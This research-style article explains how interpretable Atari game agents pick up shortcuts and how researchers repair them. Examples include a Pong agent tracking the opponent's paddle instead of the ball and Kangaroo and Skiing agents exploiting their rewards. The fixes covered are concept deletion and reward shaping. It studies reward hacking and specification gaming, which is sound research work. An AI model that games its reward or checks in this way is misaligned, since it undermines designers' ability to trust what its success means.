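# Removing shortcuts from interpretable game-playing agents by deleting, adding and editing concepts

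## Interpretable game-playing policies and the shortcut found in Pong

Interpretable game-playing agents are programs that learn a game by trial and error and choose their moves using concepts, which are quantities a person can read, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball. A person can inspect both the concepts and the rules that combine them, and can sometimes discover that an agent plays well for a bad reason. They can then try to fix the agent by deleting a concept, adding a missing one, or rewriting the rules by hand. Much of the research on such repairs uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, and a good part of it stems from one discovery about Pong, the simplest of those games.

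The agents are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a reward, which in Pong is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. The agent's policy is the function that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting slightly less than near ones. Nobody explains the game to the agent, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. That can include a shortcut, which is a cue or strategy that earns reward in training but differs from the one the designer intended and fails when conditions change. In Pong, the intended cue is the position of the ball.

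Most agents of this kind are neural networks that take in screen pixels, and it is hard to work out the reasons for a move from a network's weights. Two common training methods in this literature are deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward of each available action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Both methods can also train a network on a more readable description of the game.

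### Objects in place of pixels

That more readable description is usually an object-centric state, a list of the objects in the game with their properties. For Pong, the list contains the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle, the ball and the two score displays. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that produces such lists for more than 40 Atari games. The software gives each object's category, horizontal and vertical position, width, height and colour, and for some objects it adds other properties, such as the direction a skier faces.

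OCAtari has two ways of finding objects. One searches the screen for known colours in plausible places. The other reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. The team first had to work out what each byte meant, since the games' source code is not public. They let people, random agents and trained DQN agents play while the colour-based method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that correlated with each object's properties. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what moved on the screen. Some bytes need further decoding, because a game may pack several quantities into one byte or store a height as a category. Reading memory is on average 50 times faster than searching the screen, and it can follow objects that blink or overlap.

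The memory-based lists are also accurate. Across seven games, they agreed with the colour-based lists at an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious detections) of 93.9%, compared with 31.5% and 77.3% for two neural networks that discover objects by themselves. An agent that learns from OCAtari therefore starts with nearly perfect perception, which an agent in most other settings would not have. However, the lists omit fixed scenery, which OCAtari treats as background. This does little harm in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it means the agent's state doesn't include the maze walls, and no later change to the policy can make the agent respond to something its state omits.

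### Three readable forms of policy

**Concept bottlenecks.** A concept bottleneck is a layer of readable concepts through which all information must pass before the model decides anything. In image classification, where the idea took hold, one model turns an image into a vector of concepts and a second model turns that vector into a label, with no access to the image itself. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, carried the idea over to games with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These have two bottlenecks in a row:

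frames → objects → relations → action

Suppose the object layer places the agent's paddle 100 pixels from the top of the screen and the ball 130 pixels from the top. The relation layer subtracts one position from the other and calculates that the ball is 30 pixels lower. The last stage, the action selector, receives that number along with others like it and moves the paddle down. A relational concept is one computed from two objects, or from one object at two moments. SCoBots' relational concepts include distance along each axis, straight-line distance, speed, velocity and a projection of one object onto another's path. People write these functions in advance, and a designer can also let plain properties, such as an object's height, pass through.

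The action selector starts as a small neural network trained on the concepts with PPO, and a decision tree later replaces it. The SCoBots paper also tests the agents with imperfect object lists, in which each object had a 5% chance of being missed and positions had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game tested except Kangaroo.

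**Decision trees as code.** A decision tree asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in an action, so it translates directly into nested if-else statements. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, made a system called INTERPRETER that outputs policies as short Python programs. One branch of its Pong program, in lightly altered notation, runs as follows:

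```
if player_y - ball_y > -0.59 and ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25:
        move = "LEFT"
    else:
        move = "RIGHT"
```

The positions are rescaled values, and in Pong the joystick's left and right move the paddle down and up. The first condition contains an oblique test, which is a test on a combination of features, in this case the difference between the paddle's height and the ball's. A tree limited to single features can test whether the paddle is high and whether the ball is high, but it needs many such tests to approximate whether the paddle is above the ball. When the ball is far enough toward the opponent's side, the inner condition sets the agent's move by the height of the opponent's paddle.

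**Weighted logic rules.** Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, express a policy as if-then rules with weights, in a system named NUDGE. In their game GetOut the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One learned rule amounts to this:

0.574: jump, if the agent is close to an enemy

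A function of the two positions returns a probability that they count as close, say 0.9. NUDGE multiplies the probabilities of all the rule's conditions together and then by the rule's weight, so this rule gives the jump a score of about 0.52. If several rules recommend the same action, NUDGE combines their scores with a smoothed maximum. A softmax function then converts the scores of all the actions into probabilities. People supply the predicates, such as "close to" and "to the right of". NUDGE builds candidate rules from them by adding one condition at a time, keeps the rules that agree best with a trained neural policy, and learns the weights from reward.

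### Copying a neural network into a tree

Trees are difficult to train directly from reward, so researchers usually train a neural policy first, called the oracle, and then fit a tree to its choices. This is called distillation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why training the tree only on recordings of the oracle's play goes wrong. One mistake can carry the copy into a situation the oracle never entered, where the copy has no examples to follow and errs again. A copy that errs with probability ε on the oracle's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the current copy, labels each state it reaches with the action the oracle would take, adds these examples to the data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018),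 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted this loop to trees in an algorithm called VIPER, which SCoBots use. VIPER weights each state by the difference between the oracle's estimate of future reward there and its estimate after the worst available action. States where a wrong move could lose more future reward therefore appear more often in the tree's training data. On Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needed one of 7,967, but in Kohler and colleagues' own Pong experiments, trees of equal size scored about the same under either weighting.

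A distilled tree tends to copy the oracle's flaws along with its skill, which makes it useful for finding those flaws. But the tree only approximates the network, so a suspicious rule in it needs to be checked against how the agent behaves.

### The opponent's paddle as a cue

In Atari Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. Play ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained "unguided" SCoBots on the game, meaning that they didn't adjust any concepts, actions or rewards by hand. These agents averaged 17.2 and a neural agent trained from pixels with PPO averaged 16.4, so both had mastered Pong if judged by score alone.

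But on the path through the decision tree that the SCoBots paper displays, the agent chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025), which also looks for shortcuts in many other games, explains that the opponent is programmed to move its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The opponent's height therefore follows the ball's height with a slight delay.

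To measure how closely the height of the opponent's paddle tracks that of the ball, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line, was 99.6%. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%. A random agent seldom keeps a rally going, so these figures may not hold exactly for a skilled agent's longer rallies. They do show that an agent loses little early in training by following the paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that the paddle might even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen and the paddle's position may be more dependable. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on a version without the flicker.

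People had examined Pong agents before without noticing this shortcut, partly because they usually relied on importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision. For the neural agents, trained with PPO or with DQN, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such maps show which pixels are influential, but not how the network uses them. Blüml and colleagues argue that the network uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. That network would produce much the same map as one that plays as intended, so an observer would naturally conclude that the agent tracks the ball, lines up its own paddle and watches the opponent in order to shoot past it. With the tree, an observer can read the comparison directly.

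### NoEnemy and LazyEnemy

A line in a tree and a high correlation make a good case for suspicion. To settle the matter one has to separate the two cues and see which of them the agent follows. The SCoBots team used two altered versions of Pong for this:

- In NoEnemy the opponent is invisible but goes on playing as before.
- In LazyEnemy the opponent is visible but stays still after returning the ball, and moves again only once the agent has hit it back.

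Both come from *HackAtari*, a collection of Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) modified by overwriting the console's memory during play. Memory cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but LazyEnemy has to change cell 21 because the game undoes any change to cell 50 one step later. In the version that Blüml and colleagues describe, the software checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, replaces the opponent's new height with the previous one.

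Neither change makes the agent's side of the game harder for someone who watches the ball. This matters because if the game were harder, a drop in score might show only that. Delfosse and colleagues had a handful of people learn ordinary Pong and then play LazyEnemy. The players were weak, but their average score rose from −13.7 on ordinary Pong to −12.2 against the lazy opponent.

Results in this field usually appear as human-normalised scores, which put games with very different point systems on one scale:

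normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's average score, "random" is the score of a player who presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a human reference player. A result of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches the human. In the SCoBots paper, the Pong references are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, so the unguided SCoBot's 17.2 becomes 100 × 37.9 / 35.3, or about 107, and the neural agent's 16.4 becomes about 105. A perfect score of 21 would be only about 118. The scale measures only results, so an agent can pass 100 while playing nothing like a person.

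Delfosse and colleagues report that on NoEnemy, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, around zero on this scale. The same agents had beaten the human reference on the original game, and they received no further training in between. DQN agents dropped similarly. With the opponent hidden, the neural agent could not even catch the ball, although the ball was as visible as before.

One possible objection to this test is that none of these agents had encountered a game with a missing paddle, and a network may behave erratically on unfamiliar input whatever cue it normally relies on. LazyEnemy is less open to this objection because every object stays on the screen and only the link between the opponent's movement and the ball's is broken. In the HackAtari experiments, a PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on that game and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. When normalized with the SCoBots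 paper's reference scores, the agent's score fell from about 104 to about 23.

The agent kept a little of its skill, but this is weak evidence that it attends to the ball at all. A lazy opponent stops at the height where it struck the ball, so the position of its paddle still indicates where the shot began, and a flat shot arrives at nearly the same height.

The altered game is still winnable. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1 on it. Ordinary Pong doesn't require knowing where the opponent is either. The tree that Bastani and colleagues built in 2018 achieved its perfect score of 21 using only information about the ball and the agent's own paddle. It could not have taken the shortcut because its inputs did not include the opponent's height. The first repair of a SCoBot follows the same reasoning and removes the opponent from the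 agent's list of objects. Kohler and colleagues repaired their Pong program by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's.

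## Deciding whether the cue, the vocabulary or the reward is at fault

Both Pong repairs change the policy's inputs but not the game's reward. They can work because an agent that tracks the ball wins at least as many points as one that tracks the opponent, so training can produce the intended play once the shortcut is unavailable. In some other games, the reward favours the shortcut, and retraining the agent after deleting concepts can bring back much the same behaviour. It therefore helps to ask three questions before changing anything.

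| Question | Example of a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy read a cue it should not? | A Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle | Delete the concept and retrain, or rewrite the test by hand |
| Can its concepts and tests express the intended cue? | A tree with single-feature tests can only approximate "the paddle is above the ball" | Add a relation or an oblique test |
| Does the intended behaviour earn more reward than the shortcut? | A Kangaroo agent punches monkeys instead of climbing to the joey | Change the reward |

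Answering the first question requires both reading the tree and running a test like LazyEnemy. The second can be answered without an experiment, by trying to write the intended rule using only the concepts and tests the policy has. If that is impossible, retraining won't produce the rule. A neural oracle may still learn it, because a network can subtract one position from another internally, but the tree distilled from it needs the difference as an input.

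Deciding whether the reward is at fault requires adding up the reward that each way of playing earns. Inspecting the policy is not enough, because a decision tree that punches monkeys may use exactly the right objects for doing so and therefore show nothing wrong.

Deleting a concept cannot fix a fault in the reward. Training searches the policies an agent could learn for the one with the highest expected total reward. Deleting a concept rules out the policies that use it, but doesn't change the expected reward of the rest. In Pong this is enough, because the best remaining policies track the ball. In Kangaroo the remaining policies still include ones that stay on the bottom floor and throw punches, and if these had a higher expected reward than climbing before the deletion, they still do. Hiding the monkeys would also remove information the agent needs to dodge them on the way up.

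In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as editable code. They advise researchers to report changes to a game's appearance, dynamics and reward separately, because some changes alter the objective itself. An agent that does badly in a test after the reward changes may still be pursuing the old objective competently.

Some faults lie outside the cue, the vocabulary and the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* and distinguish agents that exploit a reward from agents that break a constraint their designers thought the environment enforced. When an agent breaks such a constraint, the obvious thing to repair is the environment.

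### Kangaroo: paying for the climb

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo on the bottom floor whose joey is held captive on the top floor. Monkeys get in the way, and punching them earns points. In the HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times the score of the goal described in the manual, so agents stay low and punch. Agents do the same in JAXtari, whose code is independent of the original cartridge, so a quirk of the original software is unlikely to be the cause.

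The SCoBots repair adds a second reward to the game's own. Delfosse and colleagues define this expert reward as a weighted sum of the concepts the agent already extracts:

R_exp = Σ α_g · g, summed over the concepts g in the current state

Each g is a number such as a distance or a speed, and a person sets its weight α_g. A positive weight rewards the agent in proportion to g, a negative weight penalises it, and a weight of zero leaves the concept out of the reward. Because the policy and the reward use the same readable quantities, a person can check both. Weighting concepts this way is a form of reward shaping, the general technique of adding intermediate rewards to help an agent learn.

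For Kangaroo the reward is a short program. In simplified notation:

```
floor = round_up((player_y - player_height - 16) / 48)
if episode_just_started or player_just_crashed:
    reward = 0
else:
    if floor is even:
        reward = -dx
    else:
        reward = dx
    reward = reward - dy / 5
```

The first line calculates which floor the kangaroo is on, from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom. If its vertical position is 150 and its height is 24, then (150 − 24 − 16) / 48 is about 2.3, which rounds up to 3, the bottom floor. The next test sets the reward to zero at the start of an episode or after a crash, presumably because the game then moves the kangaroo back to its start, and the reward would otherwise count that change in position as walking.

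The remaining lines reward movement. dx is the number of pixels the kangaroo has just moved to the right, and dy is the number it has moved down the screen. Moving right earns reward on floors 3 and 1, and moving left earns reward on floors 2 and 0, so the rewarded route zigzags up the level. Upward movement makes dy negative, so subtracting dy / 5 rewards climbing at a fifth of the rate for walking. A two-pixel step to the right on the bottom floor earns 2, and a five-pixel climb earns 1. Pacing back and forth on one floor earns nothing overall, because every step back cancels a step forward.

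The main text of the SCoBots paper describes this reward as based on the distance to the joey, but the program never uses the joey's position and instead encodes the route for one layout. An agent could earn the reward by learning "right on this floor, left on the next" without attending to the ladders, which would itself be a shortcut. JAXtari lets researchers move the ladders, which would test this directly, but the SCoBots experiments on altered games were limited to Pong.

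The repair worked on the original layout, where guided agents completed the level in 100% of evaluations and unguided SCoBots and neural agents did not complete it. This success can't be credited to the reward alone, because the guided agents also had fewer concepts, saw only the two objects closest to the player, and lacked ten of the 18 actions. The missing actions included all eight that combine a punch with a direction, though the agents could still punch while standing.

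The scores don't fit easily with the explanation that punching earns more points than climbing. Guided agents averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for unguided SCoBots, 790 for neural agents and 3,035 for the human reference. If punching earned more, we would expect the guided agents, which gave it up, to have scored less than the unguided ones. Part of the problem seems to be that agents rarely discover how many points climbing can earn.

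Another HackAtari experiment supports this reading. Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from the game and trained PPO agents on it for 10 million frames. The agents scored 0, the same as random play, while people averaged 12,200. Even with no monkeys to punch, the agents never learned to climb. When the team also started agents on random floors, some much closer to the joey, the agents learned to reach it. So the third question covers both whether the intended behaviour earns more reward and whether the agent will find that reward during training. A penalty for punching, which JAXtari offers as an option, addresses only whether the intended behaviour earns more.

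Reweighting the game's existing rewards has the same problem. In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), a system that learns the meaning of relations such as "left of" from play, agents received 20 points for completing a level and 1 point for any other reward. The agents discounted future reward by 1% per step, so 20 points nearly 300 steps away were worth about as much as 1 point now. The paper reports a trade-off in the full games between maximising reward and completing the goal.

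### Skiing: a repair that created the next fault

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, each marked by a pair of flags. The game deducts between 3 and 7 points at each step for the time elapsed, and a large reward that depends on the number of gates passed comes only at the end. The intended behaviour does earn more here, but the reward comes too late for the agent to connect it with the steering that earned it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. With a 1% discount per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

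Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distances from the skier to the two flags of the next gate:

R₁ = D(player, flag 1) + D(player, flag 2)

The bonus was meant to draw the skier between the flags, so it must increase as the skier gets closer to that point, although the printed formula has no minus sign. The agent learned to ski to a gate and stop there. This makes sense if the bonus is given at every step and depends only on position, because the skier can then collect the full bonus until the run ends by standing still between the flags, but would earn less while moving on to line up with the next gate.

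*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this kind of mistake in a model with three states: a starting state that is slow to leave, a halfway state and a goal. Only the goal has real value, and after reaching it the agent returns to the start. Suppose leaving the start takes 100 steps on average, the goal gives a reward of 20, and a designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step spent halfway. An agent that keeps going collects about 21 points every 102 steps, or 0.2 per step, while one that stays halfway collects 1 per step and never reaches the goal again. The paper proves that even slightly confusing the means with the end produces the worst possible policy, provided the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The proof covers only this model, but Skiing also has a large, rare reward and a useful position that the agent can occupy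 indefinitely.

The SCoBots team then added a second term, the skier's downhill speed:

R₂ = V(player), measured down the slope

An agent that stands still now misses out on reward at every step. The guided agents trained with both terms averaged −6,530, against −23,004 for unguided SCoBots, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for the human reference. On the human-normalised scale, the score rises from about −46 without guidance to about 83 with it. The paper describes this as reaching human scores, which slightly overstates it. The figures cannot isolate the effect of the speed term, because the −23,004 comes from the agent with no guidance, not the one that stopped at the gate. As in Kangaroo, the guided agents also had a reduced set of concepts.

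There are other ways to remove the incentive to stop. The main text of the SCoBots paper gives a different version of the flag reward, based on the change in distance since the previous step instead of the distance itself, so a motionless skier would get no reward from it. HackAtari includes a reward of 100 points each time a counter in the console's memory shows that the skier has passed a gate. This rewards the event the designer cares about, but an agent that seldom passes a gate by chance will seldom receive it. Rewarding progress gives the agent a signal that is easier to learn from but also easier to exploit.

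Reward functions written by language models can have the same flaw. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) prints the reward functions that GPT-4o wrote for separate Kangaroo skills. One gives 0.1 for any upward movement and nothing otherwise, so an agent could collect it indefinitely by going up and down a ladder. Another gives 0.2 at every step on which the kangaroo stands exactly at the bell. A higher-level controller chooses among the skills and might limit the damage, but each function rewards a means to the goal that an agent can repeat indefinitely. The hand-written SCoBots program avoids the ladder problem because it subtracts as much for moving down as it adds for moving up.

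### Learning the correction from human comparisons

The Skiing repair followed a common pattern in which a person writes a reward, trains an agent, notices a fault and edits the reward again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of this cycle with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the reward that a person has written and learns a correction g:

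repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. In each round the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs recordings of its play with recordings from a reference policy, which need not be good. A person judges which recording in each pair is better, and the method fits g to these judgements. One penalty keeps g close to zero on pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Another keeps g close to zero on the better recording in pairs it ranked wrongly, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the worse recording. Both penalties fade over later rounds in case the written reward is wrong in some other way. In Kangaroo, a person would compare recordings of a climbing kangaroo and a punching one, and the method would mainly reduce the reward for punching.

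Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. With the number of comparisons they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. But a program generated the judgements from the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judgements. On the insulin task, performance also got worse when training on the repaired reward went on long enough.

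Another drawback for interpretable agents is that g is a neural network, which a person cannot read as they can a weighted sum of concepts. However, part of the paper's theory assumes that the total reward is a linear function of known features, which is close to the SCoBots formula. Learning the weights α from comparisons might therefore keep the correction readable, though the experiments do not test this.

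*IR³* (2026), which concerns language models, splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that encourages exploits, then drops, subtracts or caps the second part. This is a form of deletion, but it acts on the reward instead of the policy's inputs. Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and keep the policy close to behaviour that people already trust. In the experiments reported in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), methods of this kind often could not both avoid the exploit and learn the best policy.

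### Pong: a better reward or a missing opponent

Pong is the only game where the SCoBots team tried both a reward change and a deletion against the same shortcut. The reward change was originally meant to help new agents score their first point.

Delfosse and colleagues estimate how rare that first point is. To beat the opponent, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its 16-pixel paddle, which sends the ball off at a steep angle. The ball can arrive anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, and the opponent returns about 22% of the steep shots. A random attempt therefore succeeds with probability 6/156 × 0.78, or about 3%, so the agent needs about 33 attempts of some 60 steps each, or about 2,000 steps. In their experiment, a random agent took 2,230 steps to score its first point.

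They then added a reward that grows as the agent's paddle gets closer to the ball's height. The wait for a winning shot fell to about 820 steps, so winning shots came 2.7 times as often. They also write that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy to master the game.

That last finding is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the paper gives no NoEnemy or LazyEnemy score for these agents. The reward also may not always have this effect, since an agent that copies the opponent's height stays close to the ball and collects most of the bonus anyway. The bonus may help mainly by making the ball useful early in training, before the agent has learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

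Deletion is more reliable because it rules out the shortcut whatever the reward. However, it also prevents the agent from using the opponent's position to aim, and by itself it adds no reward for progress towards the first point. The distance bonus leaves the opponent's position available, but it is largest when the centre of the paddle meets the ball, while winning shots come from the edges. Too large a weight on the bonus could therefore teach the agent to return every ball but win few points.

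A designer could combine the two repairs by removing the opponent from the agent's inputs and using the bonus to speed up learning. If only one is possible, deletion suits the Pong fault better, because the game's reward already favours playing by the ball and the fault is in what the agent reads.

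## Deleting concepts and retraining the agent

Deleting a concept from a SCoBot narrows the chain that leads from frames to objects to relations to an action. Delfosse and colleagues, who call this concept pruning, write the full chain as

s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

where s_t stands for the recent frames, Ω_t for the list of objects and their properties, Γ_t for the relational concepts and a_t for the action. Γ_t lists, in a fixed order, all the numbers that the relational functions return. Pruning puts smaller versions, marked with a bar, in place of the originals:

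s_t → Ω_t → Ω̄_t → Γ̄_t → a_t

The object extractor still finds everything on the screen, but the later stages receive only what a person has kept. A person can remove four things, and Pong offers an example of each:

- objects or their properties, such as the score displays or the ball's red, green and blue values
- relational functions, such as the one that names an object's colour
- the pairs of objects a function applies to, so that the agent still gets the vertical distance from its paddle to the ball but no longer gets the distance to the opponent
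- actions, such as pressing the fire button while moving, since the button has no effect in Pong

Most pruning is meant to shorten the lists of concepts, which get very long, rather than to remove shortcuts. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, describe the full list for a game with three moving objects. Distance applies to six ordered pairs, since ball to paddle and paddle to ball count separately, and the projection of one object onto another's path applies to nine. Removing one object cuts the six pairs to two and the nine to four. In games with many objects, pruning saves a lot of computing time. Delfosse and colleagues' guided agents took 8 hours 53 minutes to train on Seaquest, a submarine game, while the unguided ones took 25 hours 12 minutes. In Pong the saving was only about two hours.

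### Removing the opponent from Pong

To repair the Pong agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list, so that no concept computed later could refer to the opponent. They then trained agents on the shorter list with PPO for 20 million frames, running eight copies of the game in parallel. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each chose the actions. The team tested it every 500,000 frames and kept the version that scored best. They used three random seeds and played 20 final test episodes for each. VIPER can then distil the retrained network into a new decision tree.

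Retraining is the most resource-intensive part of the repair, but the unguided agents' results on NoEnemy, the Pong variant with an invisible opponent, suggest that it is necessary. Grandien and colleagues explain that when an expected object is missing, the relation layer enters a zero for every concept that depends on it. Running an unguided SCoBot on NoEnemy therefore amounts to deleting the opponent without retraining, and that agent played at the level of random moves.

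Removing the offending test from the old tree would not be enough either. A poster by Delfosse and colleagues shows an example tree with one test on the distance to the opponent among several on the distance to the ball. Each test has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, so whoever removes a test has to choose which branch to keep. Both branches also imitate a network that followed the opponent, so neither is guaranteed to contain a sensible way to follow the ball.

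The retrained agents averaged 17.5 points on ordinary Pong, with a spread of 1.8, against 17.2 with a spread of 1.9 for the unguided agents. With three training runs per group, the 0.3-point gap is indistinguishable from zero, so losing sight of the opponent did not measurably lower the agents' scores. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that an agent can win without observing the opponent, simply by returning steep shots.

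### Where to make the cut

In their general description of pruning, Delfosse and colleagues also write that removing the opponent from the distance relation forces the agent to rely on the ball. This would remove less than they removed in the experiment, and it probably wouldn't work.

The difficulty is that the action selector also receives plain properties. The Pong tree on the poster includes a test of whether the player's height is at most 116, for example. If the opponent's height gets through in the same way, a network can subtract one height from the other and rebuild the deleted distance. It needs very little machinery to do so. A typical hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a weight of 1 on the opponent's height and −1 on the player's, the unit outputs

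max(0, opponent height − player height)

and a second unit with the signs reversed covers the opposite case.

The same argument holds for any deleted concept g that is a function h of the concepts that remain. Take any policy π that uses g. The policy

π′(rest) = π(rest, h(rest))

makes the same move in every state without ever receiving g. A network flexible enough to compute h can therefore still play the old way, and the old way still earns the same reward. Deleting g may make the shortcut a little slower to learn, which could be enough to tip the training towards the ball, but nothing guarantees it.

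Several other SCoBot concepts could encode the opponent's position. Suppose the player's paddle is at height 100, the opponent's at 130 and the ball at 134.

| Concept left in place | What the agent can work out from it |
|---|---|
| The opponent's height, 130 | The cue itself |
| The ball's vertical distance to each paddle, 34 and 4 | The gap between the paddles, 34 − 4 = 30 |
| The height of the midpoint between the paddles, 115 | The opponent's height, 2 × 115 − 100 = 130 |
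| The opponent's height one step earlier | Nearly its present height |
| The straight-line distance between the paddles | The size of the height gap, though not its direction |
| The opponent's velocity | Whether the ball is moving up or down |

The third row works because the agent always knows its own height. The fifth works because the paddles move only vertically, so the horizontal distance between them never changes.

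Deleting relations could even make the agent harder to inspect. The network would still follow the opponent, but the tree would become larger because it can't subtract one height from the other.

Removing the opponent from the object list avoids these problems, because every entry in the table takes the opponent as an input. In Pong, this leaves no obvious proxy for the opponent except the ball. The ball's height predicts the opponent's because the two are correlated, but an agent that uses the ball's height is doing what the designer wanted.

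In other games, deleting one object may not remove the whole shortcut. If Pong gave the opponent's paddle a shadow and the software listed it as a separate object, an agent could still use the shadow to locate the paddle after the paddle was deleted. Deletion by name also depends on objects being labelled correctly. OCAtari labels them correctly, but the learned detector that Grandien and colleagues used labelled many of the trees in Skiing as the player. If a detector sometimes labelled the opponent's paddle as the ball, the agent would still receive some of the deleted information.

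The larger deletion has a drawback too, because it removes legitimate uses of an object, such as aiming away from the opponent, though this hardly matters in Pong.

### Guided and unguided scores

Delfosse and colleagues applied guidance to nine games but used deletion to remove a known shortcut only in Pong. In the others, they pruned whatever they considered unimportant for playing well. The scores for eight of the games are below, each followed by its spread.

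| Game | Unguided | Guided | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 17.5 ± 1.8 | No opponent |
| Boxing | 97.1 ± 2.2 | 69.0 ± 10.9 | No past positions, speeds or velocities |
| Seaquest | 1,055 ± 273 | 2,411 ± 377 | No relational concepts at all |
| Bowling | 106.6 ± 41.8 | 137.4 ± 24.1 | Only the four closest objects |
| Freeway | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | Only the four closest objects |
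| Tennis | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | No velocities; four actions removed |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 4,050 ± 218 | New reward; many actions removed |
| Skiing | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −6,530 ± 3,326 | New reward |

In the ninth game, Asterix, the two kinds of agent scored almost the same, at about 5,080 and 5,043.

These figures almost certainly describe the neural networks, not the decision trees. The conference version by Delfosse and colleagues plots trees and networks separately, with and without guidance, but the list of scores does not separate them. The accompanying procedure tests the best checkpoint from training, and a checkpoint is a saved state of a network. A tree fitted afterwards might score lower. The 17.5 in Pong is therefore good evidence that a network can play well without information about the opponent, but only indirect evidence about the readable policy that people would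 inspect or deploy.

The table also does not isolate the effect of any single deletion. The guided Pong agent was retrained without the opponent, but also without colours, orientation, midpoints, straight-line distances, speeds, projected paths and two redundant actions. The shorter list may have made learning easier and hidden a small drop in performance from removing the opponent. Retraining the agent with only the opponent deleted would test this, as would retraining it with only the other items deleted. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the added rewards make the effects of the deletions even harder to assess.

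The clearest loss is in Boxing, where the guided agent scores 28 points less than the unguided one, a gap far larger than the spread of either group. Its score is still well above the human reference of 4.3, but it has lost useful information, most likely about motion. The guided agent receives each object's current position but not its previous position or velocity, and its network has no memory, so it can't tell whether its opponent is stepping forward or backing away. In Pong, the guided agent kept past positions and velocities. The people who pruned the concepts evidently thought the Boxing agent didn't need motion information, but the lower score suggests that it did.

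In Seaquest, by contrast, removing every relational concept more than doubled the score, even though relations are the main thing SCoBots add to earlier concept bottlenecks. With so many objects on the screen, the full set of pairs may have been too much input for a small network. The gain is still modest on the human-normalised scale, where the guided agent rose from about 5 to about 12.

The Tennis result is odd in another way. The agent scored exactly zero with no spread, as we would expect if it avoided losing points by never starting a rally. If so, pruning left the agent with a new fault unrelated to the cues it reads.

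Pruning concepts can help the agent, hurt it or do nothing, and even people who know the game can't reliably predict which by intuition. Deleting the opponent in Pong is better justified than most of the other deletions because it was based on a diagnosis that had been tested.

### Why NoEnemy is a weak test of the repair

Delfosse and colleagues report that the guided agents can play both Pong and NoEnemy. Their success on NoEnemy follows almost automatically from their success on Pong, so the contrast with the unguided agents is less dramatic than it looks.

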